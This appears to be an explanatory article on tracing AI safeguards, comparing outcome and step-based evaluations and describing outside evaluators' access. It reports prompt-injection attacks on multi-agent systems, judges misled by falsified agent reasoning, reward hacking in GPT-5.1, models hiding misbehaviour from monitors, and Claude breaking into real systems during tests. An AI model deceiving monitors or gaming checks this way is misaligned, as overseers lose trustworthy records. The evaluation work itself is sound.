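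Google put its tracing code in a few shared libraries, because a tracing system that depends on every programmer's cooperation soon has gaps. Even so, 73 applications needed some manual work to pass on the trace context correctly. An AI developer could likewise put tracing code in the library that handles all calls to guards.

Between companies, the context has to travel in a form that both sides understand. W3C's *Trace Context*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, puts it in a header that accompanies a web request. Its example looks like this:

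`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The header's four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the parent's identifier and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the request. If the shop sends this header to an outside company's guard, the two companies can later match their records. The header doesn't require the other company to keep or share a record.

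### A request that is flagged, rerouted and answered

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant which drain cleaners are dangerous to mix. The input classifier misclassifies this as a request for help making a poisonous gas, the router sends it to the fallback model, and that model gives a sensible safety warning. The invented trace below shows times in milliseconds after the message arrives.

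| Span | Parent | Start and end | What the span records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole request | None | 0–2,010 | Status "OK" |
| 2. Input classifier | 1 | 5–45 | Score 0.83, threshold 0.70, verdict "flagged", action "reroute" |
| 3. Router | 1 | 46–1,900 | Main model requested, fallback model chosen |
| 4. Fallback model | 3 | 50–1,900 | Name of the fallback model, finish reason "stop" |
| 5. Output classifier | 1 | 1,901–2,000 | Score 0.04, threshold 0.70, verdict "clear", action "none" |
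| 6. Tool gate | 1 | None | Not called, because the model proposed no tool call |

The customer sees only a helpful answer. The tree shows that the main model never received the question, so the answer is not evidence about that model. The tree also shows a false positive that is not visible in the final output. If the shop holds its replies until the output classifier has finished, the times confirm that the whole reply was checked before the customer received any of it.

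All six records share a trace identifier. Without it, an evaluator would have to match them by time, which fails when many requests arrive in the same second. A tester faces this problem when a coding agent logs a change of model separately from the answer. With complete records, a program could also apply a rule for assigning credit, such as the six classes that Hossain and colleagues used, to every request.

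If the context gets lost, the tree can be misleading. Suppose the output classifier runs at another company, which discards the identifier. The classifier's span then starts a separate trace, and the shop's tree makes it look as if the reply went out unchecked.

### What the current conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes tracing software and a shared vocabulary, so that one company's tools can read another's traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the vocabulary for calls to models and tools. The conventions still have the status "Development". The project has moved them to a separate repository, which had no releases by June 2026.

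| | Required | Required or recommended when available | Off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a model | Type of operation, provider | Model requested, model that responded, reason it stopped, token counts | Standing instructions, input, output |
| Call to a tool | Type of operation | Tool's name, identifier of the call | Arguments, result |

Evaluators can detect a fallback from the requested-model and responding-model fields alone, if the software fills in both. The default settings are less helpful for judging a tool call, since a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund can have identical descriptions in the trace unless the developer turns on argument recording.

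Because the vocabulary isn't final, existing tracing software should keep using its old field names until a user asks for the newest ones. Two services in the same system may therefore use different names for the same field, and an evaluator who searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other.

The eight types of operation in these conventions include chatting, running a tool and retrieving documents, but not a guard's check of a message for harm. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* does define a record for evaluation results, with the name of the measure, a score, a label such as "pass", an explanation and a link to the span or response evaluated. A developer could store a classifier's score there, but would have to invent fields for the threshold, the classifier's version and the enforcement.

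Some vendors have added their own guard records. Microsoft offers a span for a guard's check and recommends placing it under the operation the guard protects. NVIDIA gives each of its guards, which it calls rails, a separate span and sets the field "rail.stop" to true when the guard blocks a request. A company that uses both products has to translate between their record formats before it can count all its blocks.

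Microsoft's arrangement works well for most checks, but not for the drain cleaner question. The input classifier was protecting a call to the main model that never took place, so the developer has to attach the classifier's span to something else, such as the whole request.

### What to record about each safeguard

An evaluator needs seven fields for each safeguard, and loses a particular conclusion when any one of them is missing.

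| Field | What the evaluator can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Version | Whether flags fell in May because attacks became rarer or because the developer replaced the classifier |
| Threshold | Whether an attack that scored 0.65 got through because of a poor classifier or a lenient setting |
| Exact input | Whether the safeguard misjudged the harmful text or never received it |
| Score | How close the decision was, and how many requests a different threshold would have flagged |
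| Verdict | Whether the safeguard fired, and therefore how often it is wrong |
| Enforcement | Whether the flag stopped anything |
| Mark for "not called" | Whether a safeguard with no verdict failed to recognize the attack or never ran |

The version has to cover everything that can change a verdict, including the instructions if the guard is itself a language model. If a cloud provider doesn't publish its filter's version, the date and the provider's name are the best substitutes.

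A recorded verdict is useful even when the trace already has a score and a threshold, because software can compare the two wrongly and a second rule can override the comparison. BARBICAN, the gateway that blocked some requests through an undocumented step, had such override rules. When the verdict doesn't match the score, the evaluator knows to look for one of these rules.

The input recorded in a trace has to be the text the safeguard received, not the text the user sent. If a safeguard reads only the first 500 words of a message and the attack begins at word 600, recording the whole message would make it look as though the safeguard had read the attack and misclassified it.

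Message text is the field most likely to be missing from a trace. Dapper records no message contents, and OpenTelemetry recommends leaving them out by default because they are large and sensitive. For live services, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. If two safeguards received the same text, both spans can refer to one stored copy, which lets an evaluator confirm that they judged the same text.

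Trace size is a constraint. The average span in Dapper took up 426 bytes. An agent's input of 5,500 tokens (pieces of words) takes up roughly 22,000 bytes as English text, about 50 times as much.

The mark for "not called" matters most when evaluators calculate a miss rate. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks and the output classifier flags 720. If the classifier checked all 1,000 answers, it missed 28% of them. If the software never called it for 200 of the answers, it missed 80 of 800, or 10%. In the second case, the missing calls account for 200 of the 280 unflagged attacks.

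A safeguard that doesn't run can't log that it was skipped, so the software that should have called it has to do so. The simplest way is to list the expected safeguards when a request arrives and record at the end whether each one ran. If one didn't, the record should give the reason, so that evaluators can tell a normal skip, such as when an earlier safeguard blocked the request, from a problem such as a timeout.

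### Sampling and rare faults

Recording everything can slow a service down. When Google traced every request in a web search cluster, the average response time rose by 16.3%, according to Sigelman and colleagues. When it traced one request in 16, the rise was 2.1%, which was within the measurement error. The first company-wide version of Dapper recorded about one request in 1,024, and some busy services recorded only 0.01% of requests.

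This is *head sampling*, in which the software decides at the start of a request whether to record it. In the usual form, it bases the decision on the trace identifier, so it keeps or drops the whole tree. The method is cheap, but at that point nobody knows what the request will lead to. If a service records a share *s* of its requests at random and a fault occurs *n* times, the chance that at least one case appears in the traces is

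1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Share of requests recorded | Chance of recording at least one of 20 faults | Faults needed for a 95% chance of recording one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 2% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | About 30,000 |

With 1% sampling, a fault that leaked 20 customers' addresses would probably not appear in any trace. Google accepted low sampling rates because it was looking for patterns that recur thousands of times on a busy service. A pattern that occurs 5,000 times appears in about 50 traces at 1%, enough to find a slow server. An evaluator needs to detect a serious harm well before it has occurred that often.

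Most AI applications have less reason to sample. A chatbot request produces a handful of spans rather than thousands, and the model takes seconds to answer, so recording should barely slow it down. Sigelman and colleagues wrote that services with dozens of requests per second could trace every request. The shop's assistant is likely to receive far fewer than that, since even two dozen per second is about 2 million a day. Storage and privacy are bigger constraints on tracing for the shop than speed is.

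*Tail sampling* postpones the decision to keep or drop a trace until all or most of the request is complete. OpenTelemetry recommends it for keeping every trace that contains an error, which head sampling can't guarantee. In OpenTelemetry's sample configuration, the collector waits 10 seconds, then keeps every trace with the status "ERROR" and a random 25% of the rest. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* adds a rule that keeps every request slower than five seconds.

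Neither rule selects for harm. An assistant that gives out a customer's address does so quickly and without an error, so its trace is no more likely to be kept than that of an ordinary chat. The shop needs its own rules. It could keep every trace in which a safeguard fired, broke down or should have run but didn't, and every trace with a score just below a threshold.

It also needs a random share of everything else. When a thief's instruction gets past every safeguard, no rule based on the safeguards' verdicts will keep the trace. An evaluator can discover harms that no safeguard recognizes in the random share, and the formula above gives the chance of catching a rare one.

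Traces kept under such rules don't represent ordinary traffic. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests and its safeguards flag 100. It keeps all 100 flagged traces and 1% of the other 9,900. About half of the stored traces are then flagged, although only 1% of the requests were. To correct for this, the evaluator has to count each randomly kept trace 100 times, and can do so only if the software recorded why it kept each trace.

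Sampling can also break up a conversation. If every message starts a new trace, sampling 1% of traces keeps isolated messages. Sampling at that rate would have kept about four of the 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged on Adam Raine's account, too few to show that the weekly count was rising. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a conversation identifier, which a developer can use to keep or drop whole conversations.

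Long agent runs need a longer waiting time. A sampler that decides after 10 or 30 seconds whether to keep a trace may discard the trace of an hour-long run before the agent takes its first dangerous step. Some harms come to light only when a victim complains weeks later, and tracing those would require keeping every trace until then.

### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

Ordinary services usually report their own failures. A database that can't answer a query returns an error code, and the start and end times in its spans show when it is slow. Dapper's users could sort traces by duration and open the slowest ones.

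The measurements that tracing software records automatically don't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. When a model explains how to bypass a lock, its span has the status "OK" and the finish reason "stop", just like the span for a recipe. A person or another model has to read the answer to tell the difference, and both make mistakes. OpenTelemetry's evaluation record lets a reviewer attach a judgment to the span afterward, so an evaluator can sort traces by harm as engineers sort them by delay.

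Error counts can even rise because the guard is working. If an application treats a blocked prompt as an error, a day when the guard stops many attacks looks like a day of breakdowns.

A missing span, like an empty trace, may mean only that nobody recorded the component. Google could not count exactly how many of its programs lacked tracing, because Dapper has no record of a program that produces no traces. An engineer investigating a slow search loses some detail when a span is missing. The gap is more serious in a safety evaluation, because an evaluator who wants to show that the tool gate checked every refund needs the missing records as evidence.

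One remedy is to require every trace with a refund to contain a span for the gate's check. A violation means either money moved unchecked or the recording is broken, and the shop needs to fix either problem. Google used Dapper similarly to check that programs with sensitive data didn't communicate with unauthorized ones. Sigelman and colleagues found that such measurements give "greater assurance than source code audits". The team that reviewed advertisements for inappropriate language also checked the traces of every new version of its software before release.

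Parent links show which component called which, but not which text influenced a decision, and this limitation matters more for agents. Suppose a thief plants a false instruction in the assistant's memory on Monday, and the assistant obeys it on Thursday while serving another customer. Thursday's trace shows an ordinary memory lookup followed by a refund, but the cause is in Monday's trace. Dapper had the same weakness with delays, since a request can be slow because of others ahead of it in a queue. The shop can connect the two traces if every memory entry includes the trace identifier of the request that wrote it.

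### Attacking an agent at every recorded step

Traces can also supply material for safety tests. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used them to attack an agent partway through its work. Their tool, AgentSeer, reads the spans recorded by MLflow, a program for tracking AI systems, and sorts them into *actions*, which are single calls to a model, and *components*, such as agents, tools and memories. The tool gives testers a list of places to attack, but it doesn't detect attacks. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSeer*, call ordinary tracing "descriptive rather than evaluative".

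The test system had six agents that analyze an online shop's sales. Four user requests led to 29 actions with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and 27 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers took the recorded input of each action, added a harmful request and ran the model again from that point. They could do this only because their traces included the complete inputs, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

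The researchers first attacked each model alone, using only harmful goals that the model had refused when asked plainly. The attacks succeeded on 15 of 38 goals for GPT-OSS-20B (39%) and 22 of 44 for Gemini (50%). They then inserted the successful prompts into the agents' recorded actions.

| How the prompt appeared to the model | Average success, GPT-OSS-20B | Average success, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
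|---|---|---|
| As a message from the user | 57% | 28% |
| As a message from an AI agent | 42% | 12% |
| As the result of a tool call | 40% | 0% |

Adding a passage that linked the agent's work to the attack raised the success rate of attacks in user messages to 53% on Gemini but lowered it to 40% on GPT-OSS-20B. A tester who found the best attack on one model and reused it on the other would have underestimated the danger there.

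Every prompt had worked on the model alone, so an agent's surroundings seem to make attacks harder, though some of the drop in these rates may be chance. When Wicaksono and colleagues repeated successful attacks from a later experiment at the same point in the agent's work, the attacks were 50% to 80% less effective. Repeating the original prompts on the model alone would show how much of the drop comes from ordinary variation.

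The averages also hide large differences between actions. On GPT-OSS-20B, success ranged from 13% at one action (2 of 15 prompts) to 87% at another (13 of 15). Chance would produce a wide spread with so few trials, but probably not that wide. Some actions are also easier for attackers to reach. Anyone can plant text on a web page that a tool might read, but few people can insert a user's message between two internal agents, so the figures for tool results are more realistic.

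In the later experiment, the researchers took 15 goals that their attacks on GPT-OSS-20B alone had failed to achieve and tried them again inside the agent, refining each prompt over several rounds. Some of these attacks succeeded, so the researchers concluded that agents have weaknesses that tests of the model alone can't find. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the attacks on the agent had five rounds, compared with four on the model alone, and started afresh at each of the 29 actions. But the average success rate at a single action was at least 37%, close to the 39% for the model alone, even though the model alone had resisted all 15 goals. Repeating the attacks on the model alone, with the same goals and five rounds, would settle how much the agent's context contributes.

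Attacks succeeded more often on actions that involved tools than on other actions, at 46% versus 37% on GPT-OSS-20B and 24% versus 15% on Gemini. The researchers report these differences as relative increases of 24% and 60%, which makes Gemini seem far more affected, but the gap is 9 percentage points on both models.

Their ranking of tools is less reliable. They describe handing work from one agent to another as the riskiest operation, with a 67% attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, and looking up knowledge as the safest, with 27%. But in the more detailed of their two 2025 papers, the tool with the 27% rate also hands work to another agent, the one that analyzes orders, so handovers had both the highest and the lowest rates.

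In a later version of the work, Wicaksono and colleagues used the results for each action to rewrite the agents' instructions automatically. On GPT-OSS-20B, the average success rate fell from 45.3% to 8.2% for direct attacks and from 43.0% to 8.0% for refined attacks. On Gemini, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 16.7% to 6.4%. These rates would also fall if the new instructions made the agents refuse legitimate work, so a shop that adopted the instructions would have to check that it still got correct sales reports.

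## When do traces mislead, and when is the outcome the better test?

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on a refund for a smashed vase. The tester expects the assistant to look up the order, examine the customer's photo, read the refund policy and then pay. If the assistant reads the policy first, it still pays the customer the same $40, but it fails a test that requires the expected sequence.

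In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic calls testing for an exact sequence of tool calls "too rigid". Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect, so such a test penalizes good solutions. Anthropic says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". But its own sample test for a refund agent requires calls that verify the customer's identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

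Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, give similar advice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* but distinguish between simple and complex tasks. Their simple example is a question about today's weather, which has one sensible route, so a test can require the agent to search the web instead of answering from memory. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools and recommend checks on the outcome, such as a model judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully and safely. Even this outcome check uses the trace, because the judge must read the steps to decide whether they were safe.

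### The case for outcomes

Outcomes are the better test when the harm is in the end state. If the shop wants to know whether money went to the wrong card, it can check the payment records, and nothing the assistant writes about its own work can change the result. The same check works on two vendors' assistants with completely different components, even if neither vendor shares a trace.

Steps that look careful can also be a poor guide to results. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents that add features to software in stages, and compares runs of the same stage in which the agent's own final tests passed or failed. On average, the code passed 52.9% of the hidden tests when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. An evaluator who gave credit for passing self-tests would therefore be rewarding a difference of only 5 percentage points.

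*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports that coding agents skipped a formal final check more often in runs that solved the problem than in runs that didn't. Skipping the check probably doesn't help agents succeed, since they may skip it when a task is easy. But a test that required the check would still penalize successful runs more often than failed ones.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models procedures to carry out with simple arithmetic tools. They scored the final answer separately from how well the model had followed the procedure. For three of the models, the two scores were far apart.

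| Model | Compliance with the procedure | Checks on the overall order of steps passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91% | 62% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 15% | 94% |

Someone who chose between the last two models by compliance would pick Qwen3-Next and get less than half as many correct answers. DeepSeek failed most of the checks on step order and still got nearly everything right. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models sometimes run steps in parallel when the procedure lists them in sequence. Doing so is harmless in arithmetic but could be dangerous if one of the steps is a payment.

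Outcome checks can be faulty, as some were in the airline benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and ran the model in less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. Anthropic therefore doesn't accept a score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

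### Required paths and forbidden steps

The objection to fixed paths doesn't apply to a rule that forbids a particular step. Before it pays, the assistant can look up the order, examine the photo and read the policy in any of six sequences. A test that requires one sequence fails the other five. A rule against paying before all three checks are complete accepts all six and still catches every run in which the assistant pays too early.

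Software that enforces rules while an agent works has to treat wrong actions and missing steps differently. It can block an early payment as soon as the agent proposes it, but it can't flag a missing confirmation email until the run ends, because the agent might still send one. Elkoussy and Perez's rule-checking system, AgentLTL, checks for missing steps only after the run.

How the software responds to a violation also affects compliance. When it blocked a violation with a warning but let the agent proceed if it insisted, compliance rose for five of the seven models. When it ended the run after repeated violations, three models complied less than they had with no enforcement. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm, for example if the agent has taken a customer's payment but hasn't yet made the booking.

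A list of forbidden steps can still miss the purpose of a policy. In the flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed, the airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, but it let passengers change cabin. The model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed in the higher cabin, so neither step broke a rule. The test checked the outcome rather than the steps, and its check was too narrow. The expected outcome was a refusal, so the model's solution counted as a failure.

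In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the behavior disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any route to a change. Whether the agent had done well depended on what the airline wanted, which an evaluator couldn't learn from the agent's steps or the final booking.

### Rules that code checks and rules that models check

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that turns an agent's written instructions into a list of rules and checks recorded runs against them. A language model writes the rules and a separate model call judges each run, so AgentPex can make the same kinds of mistakes as other model judges even though it works from rules. People spot-checked 13 violations it had reported in agents' replies and found no false alarms.

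The researchers applied it to 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one rule. Most of the violations were trivial, however, so this count makes corrupt success look more common than it was. Across all 140 Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. The instructions forbid this, but it does not necessarily change the result.

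An average over all the rules can hide serious violations. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest overall of the three models tested, with 62.9 out of 100, but it was the only one that changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity, which it did seven times. Sharma and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue" if a monitor reports every slip of style alongside serious breaches.

AgentPex can't replace checking the database, because some errors, such as a wrong entry, don't reliably show up in the conversation. At one cutoff, its score for rules about replies flagged only 48% of the runs that failed the benchmark.

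*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses ordinary code to check which files an agent searched for and opened, and whether it had permission to read them. The same record always gets the same verdict. The code tests whether the agent stayed within limits on evidence, time and access, without requiring it to follow a particular series of steps.

Flynt's main example is an agent that wrongly reported that a page did not exist, without ever opening it. Two model judges rated its reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval scored it zero. Comparing the reply with the correct answer would have caught the error, although Flynt presents it as a failure that tests of final answers can't detect. The judges had neither the correct answer nor the trace.

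The record adds more in another of Flynt's cases, where an agent had to work out what a human resources employee could have known. The agent broke the limits on that employee's access seven times by opening meeting transcripts, which would have been violations even if its answer had been right.

| Type of check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads recorded actions | Whether the agent opened a file, had permission and acted in an allowed order | Whether the agent understood the file, or anything that the software didn't record |
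| Model that reads the trace | Whether a reply is misleading or a reason for a refund makes sense | Whether an action really happened, unless it compares the agent's claim with the record |
| Check of the end state | Whether the booking exists or the money moved | How the agent got there, or harm outside the systems checked |

Missing records limit the first two checks. If a developer pastes a document's text into an agent's instructions, GroundEval can't detect that the agent relied on it, because no tool call took place. Flynt drafts the rules from observed runs, so a human reviewer also has to notice any necessary check missing from those runs.

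### An agent's reasoning can mislead its judge

Many tasks have no database to check, so developers ask a model to read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much the agent's written reasoning affects that verdict.

In one study, researchers took 800 recorded runs of agents carrying out tasks on websites. They kept every action and screenshot the same and had a model rewrite only the reasoning. Nine judge models then assessed the original and rewritten versions. A judge that relied on what the agent did should have given the same verdict on both.

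In one run, an agent tasked with finding a hotel package starting on March 30 clicked March 31. The rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had selected March 30 and that the website had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, although the record of the click was still there.

Invented progress like this had the largest effect. GPT-4o wrongly passed 29% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% with the rewritten version, reversing 42% of its correct failure verdicts. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase of this kind, not the share of verdicts that changed. The error rates of Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, typically raised error rates by 5 to 10 points.

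Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning only partly helped. With the warning, invented progress raised GPT-4o's error rate by 18 points instead of 27. Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also lowered the share of real successes the judges recognized, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The researchers think this happened because a series of clicks is hard to interpret without an explanation.

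The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. The agents didn't write the misleading reasoning themselves, so the experiment measures how vulnerable judges are, not how often agents exploit them. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to real use, the researchers told one agent to describe problems plainly and another to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both agents succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

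A developer could have the judge assess every run twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and send the disagreements to a person. In the hotel example, a judge that hadn't seen the reasoning would probably have noticed the wrong date.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A judge that correctly calls a run unsafe may still be unable to locate the mistake. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on runs that averaged 24 steps and involved no attacker. The runs were unsafe because of the agents' own mistakes, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient. Most of the runs were synthetic, with mistakes the researchers had inserted.

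The table gives the best model's score on the 536 synthetic runs. The scores are versions of F1, out of 100.

| What the judge had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run was unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps | 58 | 90 |
| Find the risky steps and name the exact type of mistake, out of 12 | 37 | 73 |

Even the 58 is generous, because a judge got credit for any step within three of the right one. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help. The models also did much worse when they saw only the first part of a run, as a live monitor does. When Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe run just after its first risky action, the best score for detecting danger was 64.

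These judges may be good enough for choosing which runs a person should read. They are much less useful for deciding what to repair, because the repair depends on which step failed. An assistant that refunded the wrong customer because it misread the order needs a different fix from one that did so because it skipped the identity check.

Judging is easier when the software records an explicit error. *AgentLens* (2026) describes how models reviewed full coding runs and found a crash in the software around the agent. The crash left little sign in the final answer, but the record included the error that ended the run. In another set of runs, 20 of 21 reviews of the model Kimi K2.6 reported malformed tool calls. *AgentLens* attributes these to a fault in OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to models, which a test of outcomes alone would have counted against Kimi.

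### High agreement that means little

Evaluators often test a model judge by measuring how frequently it agrees with another method. Elkoussy and Perez compared a model judge with a formal rule on 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about code. The rule counts an answer as supported if every file name, identifier and number in it appeared in a tool's results. The judge read each run and decided whether the results supported every factual claim in the answer.

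The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the runs, which sounds fairly good. But *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The formula is

*kappa* = (*agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Both methods usually gave the same answer, "unsupported". The rule called 20.9% of the answers supported and the judge called 6.4% supported. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both say "supported" on 1.3% of the runs (0.209 × 0.064) and both say "unsupported" on 74.0% (0.791 × 0.936). Chance agreement is therefore about 75.4%, and

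*kappa* = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

In the same way, two forecasters in a desert can agree on most days without ever predicting rain on the same day.

The published percentages also determine roughly how many of every 1,000 runs fall into each combination of verdicts.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: supported | 25 | 184 |
| Rule: unsupported | 39 | 752 |

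Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to the rarity of "supported" verdicts. They conclude that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary, but not sufficient, for an answer to be supported. The table contradicts this conclusion. The two methods mostly approved different answers, and 39 of the 64 answers the judge approved failed the rule.

The disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong. A refusal passes the rule automatically because it contains no names or numbers to look up, which probably explains some of the 184. The judge may have missed unsupported details in some of the 39. To find out, people would have to check a sample of runs from each cell, because a random sample of 100 from all runs would contain only two or three that both methods marked "supported".

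### Runs with a normal pattern of tool calls

Some monitors ignore the content of a run and look only at the number, order and variety of the agent's tool calls. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a study of this method in the summary of a conference talk. Across 656 runs of Claude models, Datadog reports 100% precision at detecting misbehavior on well-defined tasks, but says the method stopped working on vague ones. About 30% of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until Datadog compared their outputs.

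A precision of 100% means that every run the monitor flagged was a real case, but the monitor may have missed others. If it correctly flags 10 runs and misses 90 other real cases, its precision is still 100%.

Misbehavior could leave an ordinary pattern of calls. For example, an agent that reads every file it should and then writes a false summary makes the same calls as an honest one.

The figures are weak evidence because the summary doesn't include Datadog's definition of misbehavior or the number of runs flagged, and the company has a commercial interest in monitoring. The admission that the method has a blind spot is more credible than the reported perfect precision, because the blind spot makes this kind of monitor look less useful.

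### Trace measures as targets

A trace-based measure can stop being useful when people or models have a reason to improve their score on it. Suppose the shop rewards the team running its guard based on how many messages the guard flags. The team lowers the threshold for flagging, and the shop repeats a test with 20 attacks and 80 harmless messages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 12 | 17 |
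| Harmless messages flagged | 4 | 40 |
| Attacks that caused harm | 3 | 3 |

Flags have more than tripled, but the same number of attacks cause harm, because the model was already refusing the five attacks the guard now catches. Another 36 customers with harmless questions get a refusal. If the shop rewarded the team for few flags instead, the team could meet that target by switching the guard off.

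Training can also make a model's traces misleading. In a passage reposted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI described a bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools during GPT-5.1's training. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release. An evaluator who counted browser calls would have concluded that the model was checking more of its answers.

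Even an instruction can raise a trace measure without improving the answers. When Elkoussy and Perez told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence it had retrieved or refuse, the share of its answers that passed their formal rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 48.8% to 48.1%. Most of the additional passing answers were refusals.

A scoring formula can let an agent raise its score by adding harmless calls. GroundEval multiplies an agent's score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the rate of access and timing violations across its tool calls. An agent that breaks the rules in 7 of 14 calls keeps 25% of its score. If it makes the same 7 violations but adds 56 harmless searches, *v* drops from 50% to 10% and it keeps 81%. A separately reported count of violations would be 7 in both cases.

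*Gaming the Judge* cites work by Baker and colleagues, who found that models can learn to hide misbehavior when training penalizes signs of it in their reasoning. The traces then look cleaner, but evaluators lose a way to detect the problem.

Trace measures can still work as training targets if the steps lead to the result and the reward also depends on the outcome. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward that was half compliance with the procedure, a quarter correct answers and a quarter similarity to a reference solution. On types of procedure it had not been trained on, its correct answers rose from 8% to 46% and its compliance from 63% to 80%. They didn't train a version on compliance alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers.

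The shop could reward its team for reducing both stolen refunds and the number of customers wrongly refused. It could then use the number of flags to investigate why those results changed, without giving anyone a reason to raise or lower the flag count.

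## Who should see the traces, and what does access cost?

The shop can read its own traces at any time, but an outside evaluator can read only what the shop agrees to share. The shop's model provider may likewise tell the shop very little about the filters that protect its assistant.

### What each level of access can settle

Suppose an evaluator sends the shop's assistant 100 attacks, and 4 end in a harmful answer. The table shows this invented example at four levels of access.

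| What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Attacks succeed 4% of the time | Why the other 96 failed |
| Answers, with a flag whenever a safeguard fired | A safeguard fired on 3 of the 4 harmful answers, so the system detected them and let them through | Which safeguard fired, and why the answers still went out |
| Full component records | The output classifier flagged all three but was in detect mode | Whether anyone at the shop knew, and whether the records are complete |
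| Whatever the shop's own staff can see | The team chose detect mode for a one-week trial and forgot to end it | Harms that nobody at the shop has noticed |

Someone choosing between two assistants may need only their answers, while an evaluator who has to recommend a repair needs the component records. Evaluators need staff-like access to answer questions about the company itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model. Apollo does this kind of work and wants more of it, but the argument is sound, because testing a finished model can't show what the company does when a monitor flags a problem.

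Reading internal records has changed at least one assessment. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behavior was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of that report for METR. They agreed that the risk was low but credited the limits of the models' abilities more than the safeguards or the training, according to a Japanese news account by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The internal version also described past cases of worrying behavior and how the monitoring had responded. After reading these, the reviewers judged the monitoring to be weaker, and two ways a model could sabotage safety research to be riskier, than they would have from the public version.

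Access to the underlying data can also expose simple errors. METR (2026) used non-public material to review an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Sometimes a company finds an error itself while preparing to share its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

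### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six team members have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to 春夏冬, the company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture.

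METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly what access it received and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

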